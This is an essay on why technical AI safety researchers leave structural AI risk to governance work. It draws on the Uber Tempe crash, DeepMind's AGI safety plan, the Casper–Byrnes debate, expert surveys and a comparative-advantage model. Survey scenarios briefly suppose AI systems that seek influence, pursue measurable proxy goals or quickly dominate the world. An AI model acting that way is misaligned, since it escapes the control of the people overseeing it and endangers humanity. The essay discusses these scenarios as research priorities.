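# Why technical AI safety researchers set structural risk aside: tractability and the division of labor

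## What structural risk is and who might be expected to study it

Structural risks from artificial intelligence are harms that arise from the incentives and interactions of many actors, and that changing one person's or one system's behavior would not have prevented. Climate change is the usual comparison, because burning fossil fuels does damage even though the engines work as designed and hardly any drivers want a warmer planet. With AI, a market might tip toward monopoly, or armed forces might adopt weapons they consider unsafe because they expect their rivals to do so. People who study the dangers of AI disagree about who should work on such problems. Technical safety researchers, who are trained mostly in mathematics and machine learning, have given them little attention. A common defense is that this training is of little use for problems of markets and politics, so the work belongs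 to others.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The term comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article by the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) for the law and security site Lawfare. They observed that analysts at the time sorted the dangers of AI into two categories, misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that a person used AI unethically, for instance to fake a politician's voice. Accidents meant that a system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies aimed at that step: ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. The chain of causes is often much longer, so there are many more places where policy could intervene.

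Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railroad system of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that a government had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped start and spread a war that many scholars attribute largely to defensive decisions and uncertainty. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still argue over how much the railroads mattered, so the example is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for proving its importance.

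One way to tell the approaches apart is to ask whether the risk would remain if one agent behaved differently. Someone who thinks about misuse imagines a malicious individual with other motives or less access, while someone who thinks about accidents imagines a more patient or more competent engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start by assuming that in many situations such a change would barely change the level of risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Asking about the slope is practical because, if any of a hundred hikers could start the slide, a policy aimed at hikers has to stop all of them.

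AI and the structure in which people compete can each affect the other. By 2019, analysts had worked out AI's effect on that structure in most detail for nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike. Better data collection and processing might let a rival track missiles and submarines that were previously safe from discovery. A government that fears losing its deterrent then has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. AI would have made the resulting war more likely, even if no AI systems were used in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe left open how plausible this scenario is. They saw similar mechanisms in cyber conflict, if AI helps attackers more than defenders, and in markets, if it favors large firms.

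The structure can also change how people build and use AI. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents, but he expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did and it was at a disadvantage against opponents "operating at machine speed." The pressure to adopt them would remain even if engineers were more careful.

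### The Uber crash as a hard case

Structural causes are harder to identify when the harm looks like an ordinary accident. On March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car had detected Herzberg in time, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they worried that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' vehicles. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

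The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such crashes, finished its inquiry nine months after that article appeared and gave a more complicated account. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labeled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, then a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software dropped the record of where she had been, so although she was walking, it repeatedly treated her as a stationary object outside the car's path.

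The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Then a feature called action suppression delayed braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently. By then the system could no longer avoid the crash, and its design did not allow hard braking just to lessen the impact. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. The remaining safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone.

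So the early commentators were partly right that there was a technical failure. The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Another contributing factor was Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The investigators also faulted Arizona's oversight and noted that federal regulators had set no required safety standards for automated driving systems. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*, 2019), which is close to how Zwetsloot and Dafoe had put it. But the board did not name competitors or the chief executive in its statement of causes. There is strong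 evidence that Uber's safety culture was poor, but the claim that market pressure produced it is based on weaker reporting.

In the Tempe case, the answer to the counterfactual question depends on whether one asks about the crash or the continuing risk, and on whether the "one agent" is a person or a firm. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. A change in one person's behavior would likely have saved Herzberg, so the crash as a single event does not count as structural risk. Changing one operator's behavior might not have removed the continuing risk that Uber's test program posed to pedestrians. The investigators described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, and a different operator might well have drifted in the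 same way on another night. But if the agent is Uber, the continuing risk does not count as structural either, because Uber could lower it on its own. After the crash it took steps to do so, for example by making Volvo's automatic braking available again.

### Google DeepMind's definition

Six years later, the idea reappeared in a more formal classification of risks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's long plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work. Dafoe contributed to the paper, which divides the dangers into four areas. Misuse keeps its old meaning. The paper splits the old category of accidents into misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it causes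 harm without knowing. The fourth area is structural risk, which the plan does not cover.

They define structural risks as harms that arise from dynamics among several people, organizations or AI systems, and that nobody could have prevented simply by changing "one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls." Zwetsloot and Dafoe had offered a similar condition as a starting assumption about many situations, but under this definition a harm must meet it to count as structural. The condition is also stricter than theirs, because it counts an AI system as an agent whose behavior could be changed. The Tempe crash does not qualify, because either a watchful operator or a better braking design might have prevented the death.

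The same document contains a second definition that does not quite match. The chapter on risk areas defines structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes build up slowly enough that, in principle, there is plenty of time to counteract them. A nuclear crisis that runs out of control within hours easily meets the first definition, but it meets the second only if one counts the years in which AI gradually weakened deterrence. The chapter's examples are broad, including both the gradual transfer of political and economic responsibilities to AI and artificial companions that distract people from real relationships, a harm that a person could partly avoid by changing their own habits.

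### A class of risks or a way of looking at any risk

Shah and colleagues caution that their four areas overlap and are not a categorization. That caution reflects an older dispute about what "structural" describes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote of a structural *perspective*, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum essay that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, takes the word "perspective" literally. On that reading, one can examine any risk, including accidents and misuse, by asking which incentives make it worse. It then makes sense to ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, and how far changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. It makes no sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural, or how much priority structural risk deserves.

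The essay does allow two useful groupings, one for each direction of cause: AI risks with structural causes, and risks that are not really about AI but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. Both overlap with accidents and misuse. In a later comment, the essay's main writer doubted whether even these groupings were worth keeping, because things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often all at once, and it is unclear what it would mean to call a case "mostly" one of them.

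Other writers treat structural risk as a class of risk. Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) divides it into structural causes, causes that lie in AI systems, and harmful feedback loops between the two. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine learning researcher David Krueger wrote that the large majority of the existential risk from AI is structural. The same post recommends the *Clarifications* essay as a primer, even though the perspective reading rules out claims about what share of risk is structural.

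Krueger mainly objected to the vocabulary. "Accident" suggests to him that nobody could have seen the harm coming, and "misuse" suggests a villain, whereas he expects negligence by people who will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind plan, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, while "structural" suggests that no one in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point about rhetoric, but he still thought that talk of accidents leads people to believe developers need only be more careful, when the incentives push them to be less careful.

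Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, defended the distinction between systems that do what their designers wanted and systems that do not. But he agreed that accident and misuse together do not cover every case. His example was a war in which both sides use advanced AI to win, each system does what its own generals ask, and humanity dies in the crossfire.

The disagreement continues. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, puts risks from interactions among AI agents in a separate category, defined by incentives and the structure of the system. One anonymous expert objected that such interactions are "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own."

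Whether structural risk is a class of risks or a perspective matters for any argument about who should do the work, because it is much harder to assign people a perspective than a set of problems. If structure is only a perspective, the engineer who designs an emergency brake needs it as much as the political scientist does, and leaving it to others would mean ignoring some of the causes of crashes. A division of labor needs a class with at least a rough boundary. The condition in DeepMind's first definition provides one, with nuclear instability inside it and the Tempe crash outside, even though poor incentives may have contributed to both.

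### The people who might take it on

Technical AI safety is research on how to build, train, test and monitor AI systems so that they do not cause harm. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. AI governance is the work of studying and shaping the institutions, laws, norms and incentives under which people build and use AI. Shah and colleagues call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and look to governance to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to help study structural risk, since many of them spend their careers studying outcomes, such as war and segregation, that can come about without anyone wanting them. They complained that most social scientists had been slow to take an interest.

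On these definitions, structural risk looks like a matter for governance, but technical researchers could finish their own part and still be left with the problem. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), a paper on safety in populations of AI agents, points out that agents which are each aligned can still take part in harmful collective dynamics. Byrnes's war is an extreme example. The boundary between alignment and structural risk also depends on how broadly one defines alignment. Some researchers have included the problem of aligning many systems with many people at once, while Shah and colleagues classify most failures of that kind as structural risk.

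Critics say technical safety researchers overlooked risks that arise among many actors because they started by picturing one superintelligent system, far more capable than any human, that maximizes a single goal. If one system decides the outcome, its goal is the obvious thing to study, and rival companies, regulators and other AI systems seem less important. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that most AI safety work does focus on the robustness, interpretability or alignment of a single system, even though a growing number of safety proposals involve several systems at once. It is harder to establish that the picture caused this focus. Krueger, who was dismayed that so few of his colleagues saw the danger as structural, noticed that even the doom stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on superintelligent AI, are full of races and of teams that talk themselves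 into cutting corners on safety.

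## The defense, premise by premise

A researcher can take arms races and careless companies seriously and still decide to work on something else. Google DeepMind's safety plan gives the clearest published reasons for doing so. In it, Shah and colleagues devote about fifty pages to methods against misuse and misalignment and about one page to structural risks, where they list examples and then set them aside.

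### DeepMind's reasons

The plan groups dangers by remedy, so that similar measures should work within each area. Restricting access to a model, for instance, helps against many kinds of malicious user. Structural risks have no such shared remedy, and Shah and colleagues write that each one often needs its own approach. They add that an AI developer would find these risks much harder to address, because doing so often requires new norms or institutions. People may even need a political debate to settle what counts as a solution.

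None of this means that structural risks are unlikely. Shah and colleagues give low probability as a reason for leaving out a different area, which they call mistakes, since they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent nearly all severe cases there. They don't give that reason for structural risks, which they call serious, though they allow that some of their examples may not count as severe harm.

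They add that much technical work will still be useful for structural risks, because better alignment techniques give governments more options. If developers can train a model toward any target they choose, a regulator can require models to meet a loosely worded standard, which would be pointless if nobody knew how to comply. This is a real contribution, but someone still has to write the standard and enforce it on firms that would rather not follow it.

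These reasons cover only what a company can do, so they are narrower than the usual defense. A company is badly placed to write norms that bind its rivals, even if its mathematicians have good ideas about how such norms might work, but a professor with the same training doesn't have that handicap. The need for separate approaches also doesn't show that work on any one structural risk would be wasted. Most diseases need their own treatments too, and doctors handle this by specializing.

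Other technical agendas draw the same boundary. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) excludes policy research while calling technical solutions necessary but not sufficient. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists how tractable 105 research areas were, and left out governance and sociotechnical work to keep to one kind of intervention. They counted an area as tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Only 53 of the 515 researchers they invited took part, and some areas received just three or four ratings. The survey could not have shown whether the same $10 million would achieve more in governance, even with a larger sample, because it included no governance areas.

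### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the division-of-labor defense needs five premises:

1. Structural risks from AI are real and large enough to matter.
2. The skills of technical safety researchers give them little purchase on these risks.
3. Other people, such as political scientists, economists and lawyers, have skills that give them more.
4. Those other people are doing the work.
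5. Technical work and structural work can go on separately, without either one needing or undoing the other.

If all five premises hold, technical researchers were right to leave structural risk to others. Shah and colleagues accept that the risks are real and come close to saying that technical skills are of little use against them. They say much less about the other premises. They leave developing approaches to "future work" and don't say who should do it.

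Technical researchers' limited ability to reduce structural risk means little without a comparison. If political scientists would make even less progress than mathematicians, the mathematicians might still be the best people available. Comparative advantage, the idea that people should do the work that requires them to give up the least other work, also depends on comparing the two groups. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, an essay by a grantmaker who funded governance work for its long-run effects, describes obstacles on the governance side too. It reports that very few people had the right interests, skills and experience, and that funders could not tell which intermediate goals would do more good than harm.

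Whether others are working on structural risk depends partly on whom one counts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of papers on AI safety with that of papers on AI ethics, a field that studies fairness and the social effects of AI. Algorithmic management of workers and unequal environmental damage appear mostly in the ethics papers, while words for catastrophic risk appear only in the safety papers. A safety researcher who assumed that ethicists were studying workplace surveillance would therefore have been right, but it would have been much less safe to assume that they were studying an arms race that ends in catastrophe.

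If nobody is doing the structural work, training and paying more political scientists might still be better than having alignment researchers switch to it. But the researchers could no longer defend setting the risk aside by saying that others were handling it well.

DeepMind's own plan contains evidence against a clean separation between technical work and governance. Shah and colleagues point out that every leading developer needs safeguards against misuse, since an attacker can otherwise move to a less secure system. The value of one company's technical work therefore depends on what its competitors do. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues more generally that how much technical safeguards reduce real harm depends on the governance around them. This gives technical researchers a good reason to learn how institutions work, but a weaker reason to build them.

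### Why researchers stayed away and whether they were right

People use the defense to make two claims. The explanatory claim is that technical researchers stayed away from structural risk because they thought their skills would be of little use. The justifying claim is that they were right to stay away. The explanatory claim can hold even if that belief was false, as long as it influenced their choices, but the justifying claim holds only if the premises are true, whatever anyone was thinking at the time.

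Whether the defense explains a researcher's choice is a separate question from whether it justifies that choice. A graduate student might ignore arms races because she thinks mathematics cannot help with them. If game theory could have helped a great deal, the defense correctly explains her decision, but the decision was a mistake. Her classmate might study the inner workings of neural networks because he enjoys it, without ever thinking about politics. If capable people elsewhere were already handling arms races well, his choice was a good one, but the defense does not explain why he made it.

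The two claims also need different evidence. The explanation needs records from when people chose their work, such as the reasons the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organization, gave in 2013 for its focus. A company's plan from 2025 is weak evidence about choices its employees may have made years earlier. Testing the justification requires finding out what happened to the neglected risks and what technical people could have done about them.

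### The exchange between Casper and Byrnes

In March 2025 two AI researchers publicly debated whether the field had the right priorities. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Stephen Casper (2025) wrote that alignment is enough for safety only if systemic effects cause no catastrophes and the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He thought both conditions highly uncertain. He compared AI to nuclear technology, which already does what its users want. Reactors produce energy and bombs destroy cities, but the danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions.

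Casper also thought it very unlikely that an AI catastrophe would begin with people following the best safety practices of their day. He wanted the safety community to put its effort into government capacity, transparency and accountability, and disaster preparation.

Steven Byrnes, who gave the example of the AI-driven war, replied in the comments. He denied that alignment researchers generally think alignment is sufficient, and asked Casper to name someone who did. He said that he and practically every colleague he could think of talked about governance and competitive races all the time. He also argued that alignment is necessary, because without it more and more people would get a profitable recipe for building powerful systems that do not care whether humans live or die. If both kinds of work are necessary, he wrote, Casper should be cheering on the alignment researchers while encouraging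 more people to do the rest.

Casper answered that he was judging people by their actions. He said large parts of the community behaved as though alignment were sufficient, including most people who worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), deception by AI systems, or alignment methods meant to scale to stronger systems. He also disagreed that safety required better alignment, and thought it more likely than not that developers were already good enough at it.

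Byrnes thought this was circular, because anyone who defines the community by its technical work will find that it does technical work. Looking beyond technical researchers, he noted that MIRI had left technical alignment for governance. He guessed that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, steered people toward technical and governance work about equally, and that the funder Open Philanthropy probably spent similar amounts on both, though he said he did not know either ratio. If Casper believed that alignment was easy, Byrnes wanted him to argue for that in a separate post. Byrnes said he would disagree with that post but agree with one about the poor state of governance.

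Byrnes then turned to biosafety laboratories, where level 4 is the strictest standard for containing dangerous pathogens. He complained that the Wuhan Institute of Virology was still studying potential pandemic viruses at level 2, which he considered inadequate, but he did not think this made inventing level 4 technology a waste of time. He wanted one group to invent the technology and make it cheap and easy to use, another to press laboratories to adopt it, a third to argue against studying such viruses at all for now, and a fourth to work to stop bioterrorists.

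He saw AI the same way. To avoid extinction, humanity must either never build superintelligence, or develop adequate safety practices and get the relevant parties to follow them. He expected every part of this to be very hard.

In his last reply, Casper agreed that level 4 protocols were good to have, and said he had never claimed that alignment solutions should not exist. He was criticizing the leading AI companies and their allies for focusing on alignment more than he thought its usefulness justified. He repeated a warning from his post that progress in alignment also speeds up AI development and makes misuse more dangerous.

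By this point Casper and Byrnes agreed that alignment techniques have some value and that institutions need much more work, but they still disagreed about whether safety requires better techniques. Casper's warning about side effects is the part of his argument that threatens the defense, because it challenges the premise that the two kinds of work can go on separately. If better alignment makes AI more profitable and the race faster, technical researchers are adding to the problem they have left to others. Byrnes's analogy does not address this possibility, although containment equipment could have a similar effect if it encouraged laboratories to try riskier experiments. Neither man estimated how large these side effects of alignment work are.

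The analogy also describes a good division of labor, in which four groups are all at work. It cannot show that AI has enough people in each group, and Byrnes's evidence on that point was partly guesswork.

Another commenter, a technical safety researcher, defended the division of labor from their own experience. They broadly agreed with Casper about the problem, but worked on technical safety because it was their "comparative advantage" and directed almost all of their donations to AI governance. They thought, without much confidence, that most technical safety researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco were in a similar position. One person's habits are weak evidence about a field, but these donations suggest that the researcher neither doubted structural risk nor cared only about technical puzzles.

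### Other explanations for the neglect

One of Casper's own explanations was that the field has always been full of people trained to solve well-posed technical problems, who went looking for more of them. This resembles the tractability explanation, but the two imply different responses to a useful new method. Researchers who stayed away because they lacked one should take up structural risk once somebody shows it to them, while not many will if habit kept them away.

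He also suspected that employers' interests contribute to the neglect of structural risk. AI companies admit that catastrophe is possible but mostly describe it as an alignment problem, and solving that problem could bring them trillions of dollars and enormous power. If he is right, we would expect researchers at companies to ignore structural risk more than equally skilled people at universities do. We would also expect them to be warier of topics that threaten their employer, such as limits on the race to build AI, than of topics that do not, such as the safety of nuclear submarines.

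DeepMind's plan leaves out structural risk, but it describes governance as "equally if not more important" than technical work and calls for common standards. A self-interested company might want such standards too, since they would restrain its rivals.

If researchers neglect structural risk because they picture a single superintelligent system, the neglect should fade as people stop believing in that picture, perhaps after a delay. We would also expect the least structural work from researchers who still think one system will dominate the world.

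Alternatively, technical researchers may never have believed in structural risk. If so, they would assign low probabilities to catastrophes with structural causes, much lower than governance researchers do.

Some researchers also hope that aligned AI will solve coordination problems for us. One commenter told Casper that most such problems are "things you can solve by being smarter," and that much more capable systems would therefore make today's institutional worries obsolete within a few decades. Casper suspected that this view depended on a small regime taking over the world, but the commenter denied that it did.

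People who hold this hope should put off structural problems that can wait until aligned AI exists. But even if they are right, they should still worry about whatever might prevent aligned AI from being built, above all a race in which developers skip safety work. The hope can also be a reason to start work early. Forethought, a research organization, expects near-term AI tools to make it much easier for groups to coordinate and hold each other to account, and somebody would have to build those tools.

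### Did researchers disbelieve in structural risk?

Disbelief is the easiest of these explanations to check, because three researchers asked about something close to it. In August 2020, for their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), they wrote to 135 people, most of them at leading organizations for AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents were to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and then estimate the probability of each of five scenarios, plus a sixth option for anything else:

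- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The survey called this "Superintelligence," after Nick Bostrom's book.
- Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they later fail catastrophically.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over its future.
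- Humans fight a war that would not have become a catastrophe without developments in AI.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

Of the survey's scenarios, war is the closest match to structural risk, and the survey referred people to work by Dafoe for details. The match is imperfect because the scenario would also include a war started by one reckless leader. The scenario about easily measured goals is also partly structural, because the damage can build up gradually across a whole society.

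The median estimate for each of the five named scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. The median for war was therefore about the same as for a single hostile superintelligence. If researchers had ignored structural risk because they did not believe in it, the estimate for war should have been much lower.

A weaker version of the explanation still holds. The median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI a combined probability of 50 percent. Someone who thought alignment research would help with all three had good reason to choose it over preventing war, even if they took the risk of war seriously.

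Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Nearly two thirds of them gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10 percent or less, while every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The published summary combines technical and governance researchers, so it can't show what technical researchers alone believed. The blogger Scott Alexander described the unpublished full paper in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. He found that policy people worried slightly more about war and misuse, and technical people slightly more about AI systems that optimize for the wrong thing. He had trouble reading the graphs, but put the difference at roughly 10 percent against 15 percent. Disbelief in a risk would produce a gap in this direction, but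 this one is far too small to explain why one group would study the risk and the other would leave it alone. The division of labor may also cause some of the gap, if people come to worry more about whatever they study.

The wording was also unclear. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to include disasters that AI could have prevented, such as a nuclear war in 2050 in a world that had failed to build advanced AI. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had meant to include them and conceded that they should have said so. Anyone who counted such wars would have given a higher figure for war without being more worried about AI's effect on international politics.

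The survey fits the single-system picture better. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since entering the field, yet that scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others. Nearly all the alternatives had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and research may lag behind changed beliefs. But tractability could produce the same lag if the older scenario offered problems that a mathematician could start on. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because its questions did not cover what anyone could do about each scenario.

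One reader tried to turn the probabilities into priorities for fields of research. The survey team warned against this in a reply, because fields and scenarios do not match one to one. For example, certain kinds of cooperation would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a larger and more recent study, also gives little support to disbelief in structural risk. Experts estimated the chance that risks in which they had expertise would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than existential catastrophe. The average estimates, assuming companies and governments add no new safeguards, were 16.6 percent for competitive dynamics (races that push developers to release unsafe systems) and about 17 percent for misalignment.

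With practical, cost-effective measures, those estimates fell to 7 percent and 9 percent. The starting points were almost the same, which matters because the study warns that a large fall may simply reflect a high starting point. The experts evidently did not think that races were harder to reduce than misalignment. However, they had in mind measures by organizations and governments, so their answers support the premise that somebody can influence races without showing that technical researchers can.

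## When specialization is the right choice

People call a risk "tractable" to mean either that somebody could reduce it or that they could reduce it themselves. The division-of-labor defense depends on this distinction, because a mathematician might have no hope of slowing a race that diplomats could slow.

### What tractability measures

The most exact definition comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. He compared causes by their importance, their tractability and how uncrowded they were. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt turned these into three quantities, which the EA Forum entry defines as follows:

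- Importance is the good done for each percent of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources that one extra person or dollar brings.

When someone multiplies the three together, the middle units cancel:

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra person) = good done / extra person

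Suppose 100 people work on a problem, solving each percent of it does 50 units of good, and 1 percent more people would solve another 0.2 percent. One more person is a 1 percent increase, so they would solve 0.2 percent of the problem and do 10 units of good. If 1,000 people already worked on it and nothing else changed, one more would be an increase of only 0.1 percent and would do 1 unit of good.

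In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the career advice group 80,000 Hours measures tractability as the share of the remaining problem that would be solved by doubling the effort aimed directly at it. A problem that a doubling would solve completely scores 8, and each tenfold drop in the share lowers the score by two points. The group finds tractability the hardest of its three factors to score, because it means predicting the future, and often has to rely on judgment. For example, aging causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health and few institutes study how to prevent it, but many scientists believe it is very hard to solve, which the group considers a major reason not to work on it now.

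On this definition, low tractability alone does not rule a problem out. If five people study a problem, doubling the effort adds only five more, who may not get far. But each of them increases resources by 20 percent, so the good done per person can still be high. Tractability is one of three factors multiplied together, so someone who calls structural risk intractable needs the other two before concluding that an extra person would be wasted on it.

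*Against neglectedness* objects that tractability is undefined when nobody works on a problem, because any effort would then be an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours avoids this in practice by assuming that every problem already gets at least $1 million a year, unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Another solution is to merge tractability and neglectedness into one factor, the percent of a problem solved per extra person or dollar, which the philosopher William MacAskill and two co-authors call leverage.

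The result also depends on how broadly one defines each problem. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to rank above broad ones, so malaria looks more promising than global health, even though it is part of global health. Comparisons in AI can easily be uneven in the same way. "Structural risk" includes everything from monopolies to nuclear war, while an alignment researcher's project may be a single question about one kind of model. The project will look more tractable even if an equally narrow structural question would be just as tractable.

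### Tractable for whom

80,000 Hours scores personal fit, or how well a problem suits the person deciding what to work on, separately from these three factors. People can add up to four points for a problem they are exceptionally suited to. Since two points stand for a factor of ten, a potential world leader in a field counts for a hundred times as much as someone with no relevant skills or no motivation. The scale is rough, but a difference of that size could easily reverse a ranking of problems.

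Even if mathematics and machine learning are little help with structural risk, and every technical researcher is therefore poorly suited to work on it, the problem could still be very tractable for political scientists. Technical researchers may also be better suited to it than they think. 80,000 Hours points out that people underestimate how much they can learn about a new problem, and that most problems allow more than one approach. Someone who cares about global health, for example, can work in a clinic, a laboratory or a parliament.

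Even a technical researcher who was better at structural work than most political scientists might be right to leave it to them, because of comparative advantage. A reader of *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, an essay about hiring, explains the idea with an example from Greg Mankiw's economics textbook. The basketball player LeBron James can mow his lawn in two hours, but in that time he could earn $30,000 by filming a commercial. Kaitlyn, the girl next door, needs four hours, in which she could earn $50 at McDonald's. She should mow the lawn, although she is half as fast, because she gives up far less by doing it.

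The essay is about people who misuse the idea. Some job candidates reason that they are the best in the world at tuning their employer's obscure database, so they should stay there and let others work at charities. They consider what they can supply but not what anyone needs. A charity may need an average graphic designer more than the employer needs a superb database expert. Someone who reasons "I am best at alignment, so I should do alignment" also fails to consider what is needed.

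80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives the example of a community that needs half its members to do research and half to do operations, but in which 70 percent are better suited to research. Some of the people better suited to research may then do more good in operations.

### An illustration with two kinds of researcher

This example uses invented numbers to show how much staffing matters. Suppose each technical researcher can produce either 10 units of alignment work or 2 units of structural work a year, while each governance researcher produces 4 units of structural work and no alignment work. The outcome is total alignment work multiplied by total structural work, so it is zero if either is missing.

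With 100 researchers of each kind, full specialization gives an outcome of 1,000 × 400 = 400,000. If one technical researcher switches to structural work, the outcome falls to 990 × 402 = 397,980, because the alignment work shrinks by 1 percent and the structural work grows by only 0.5 percent.

Suppose there are only 10 governance researchers. Full specialization then gives 1,000 × 40 = 40,000. The first technical researcher to switch still reduces alignment work by 1 percent, but the 2 units they add now increase structural work by 5 percent. As more people switch, the percentage loss from each move grows and the percentage gain shrinks, until the two are equal at 40 people. The outcome is then 600 × 120 = 72,000, 80 percent better than full specialization, even though each of those 40 people is half as good at the new job as a governance researcher and gives up five units of alignment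 work for every unit of structural work.

| Governance researchers | Technical researchers who should cross over (of 100) | Outcome if nobody crosses | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| 50 | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 30 | 20 | 120,000 | 128,000 |
| 10 | 40 | 40,000 | 72,000 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50,000 |

If G is the number of governance researchers and x is the number who cross over, the outcome is 10(100 − x)(4G + 2x). The outcome is highest when x = 50 − G, so with 50 or more governance researchers, no one should cross over.

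The 10 at the front of the formula has no effect on the best x, so in this model it makes no difference how good technical researchers are at alignment. The best x depends on how they compare with governance researchers at structural work, and on how many there are of each. If technical researchers are half as good at structural work, they should all stay with alignment only if there is at least one governance researcher for every two technical ones. If they were a tenth as good, producing 0.4 units each, they should all stay with alignment even when there are only 10 governance researchers. So low skill at structural work can justify leaving it to others, but how low it must be depends on how many better-qualified people are already doing it.

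This result disappears if the totals for the two kinds of work are simply added, with each unit weighted equally. Every technical researcher who crosses over then subtracts 10 and adds 2, a loss of 8, so specialization is always better, however few governance researchers there are. With 10 of them, the 40 moves that were best before would lower the total from 1,040 to 720. If the totals were still added but a unit of structural work were worth more than five units of alignment work, all 100 technical researchers should move.

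80,000 Hours compares the same two formulas for a pair of workers. Carlie can produce 2 units of research or 7 of outreach, and Dave can produce 1 or 3. If the outputs add, both should do outreach, for a total of 10. If they multiply, each job needs one of them, and Dave should do the research because 7 × 1 is more than 2 × 3. This holds even though he is better at outreach than at research and Carlie is better than him at both.

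An individual can't choose a career from the table alone, because the best choice depends on what everyone else does. If there are 10 governance researchers, the first person to switch to governance helps, but the forty-first makes things slightly worse. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks comparative advantage matters only in a community whose members respond to one another's choices. If Dave insists on doing outreach and outreach has room for only one person, Carlie should do research, even if a different arrangement would have been ideal.

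People may also misjudge how crowded a field is. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* describes effective altruists who compare themselves with their friends instead of the whole community. A technical researcher whose friends all talk about AI policy could easily conclude that enough people work on it. The essay about hiring adds that applicants rarely know who else is available, while employers usually do, so a technical researcher may learn more about their comparative advantage by applying for a governance job than by trying to calculate it alone. Whether the field as a whole has enough people working on policy depends on actual headcounts.

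### Whether alignment and institutions multiply

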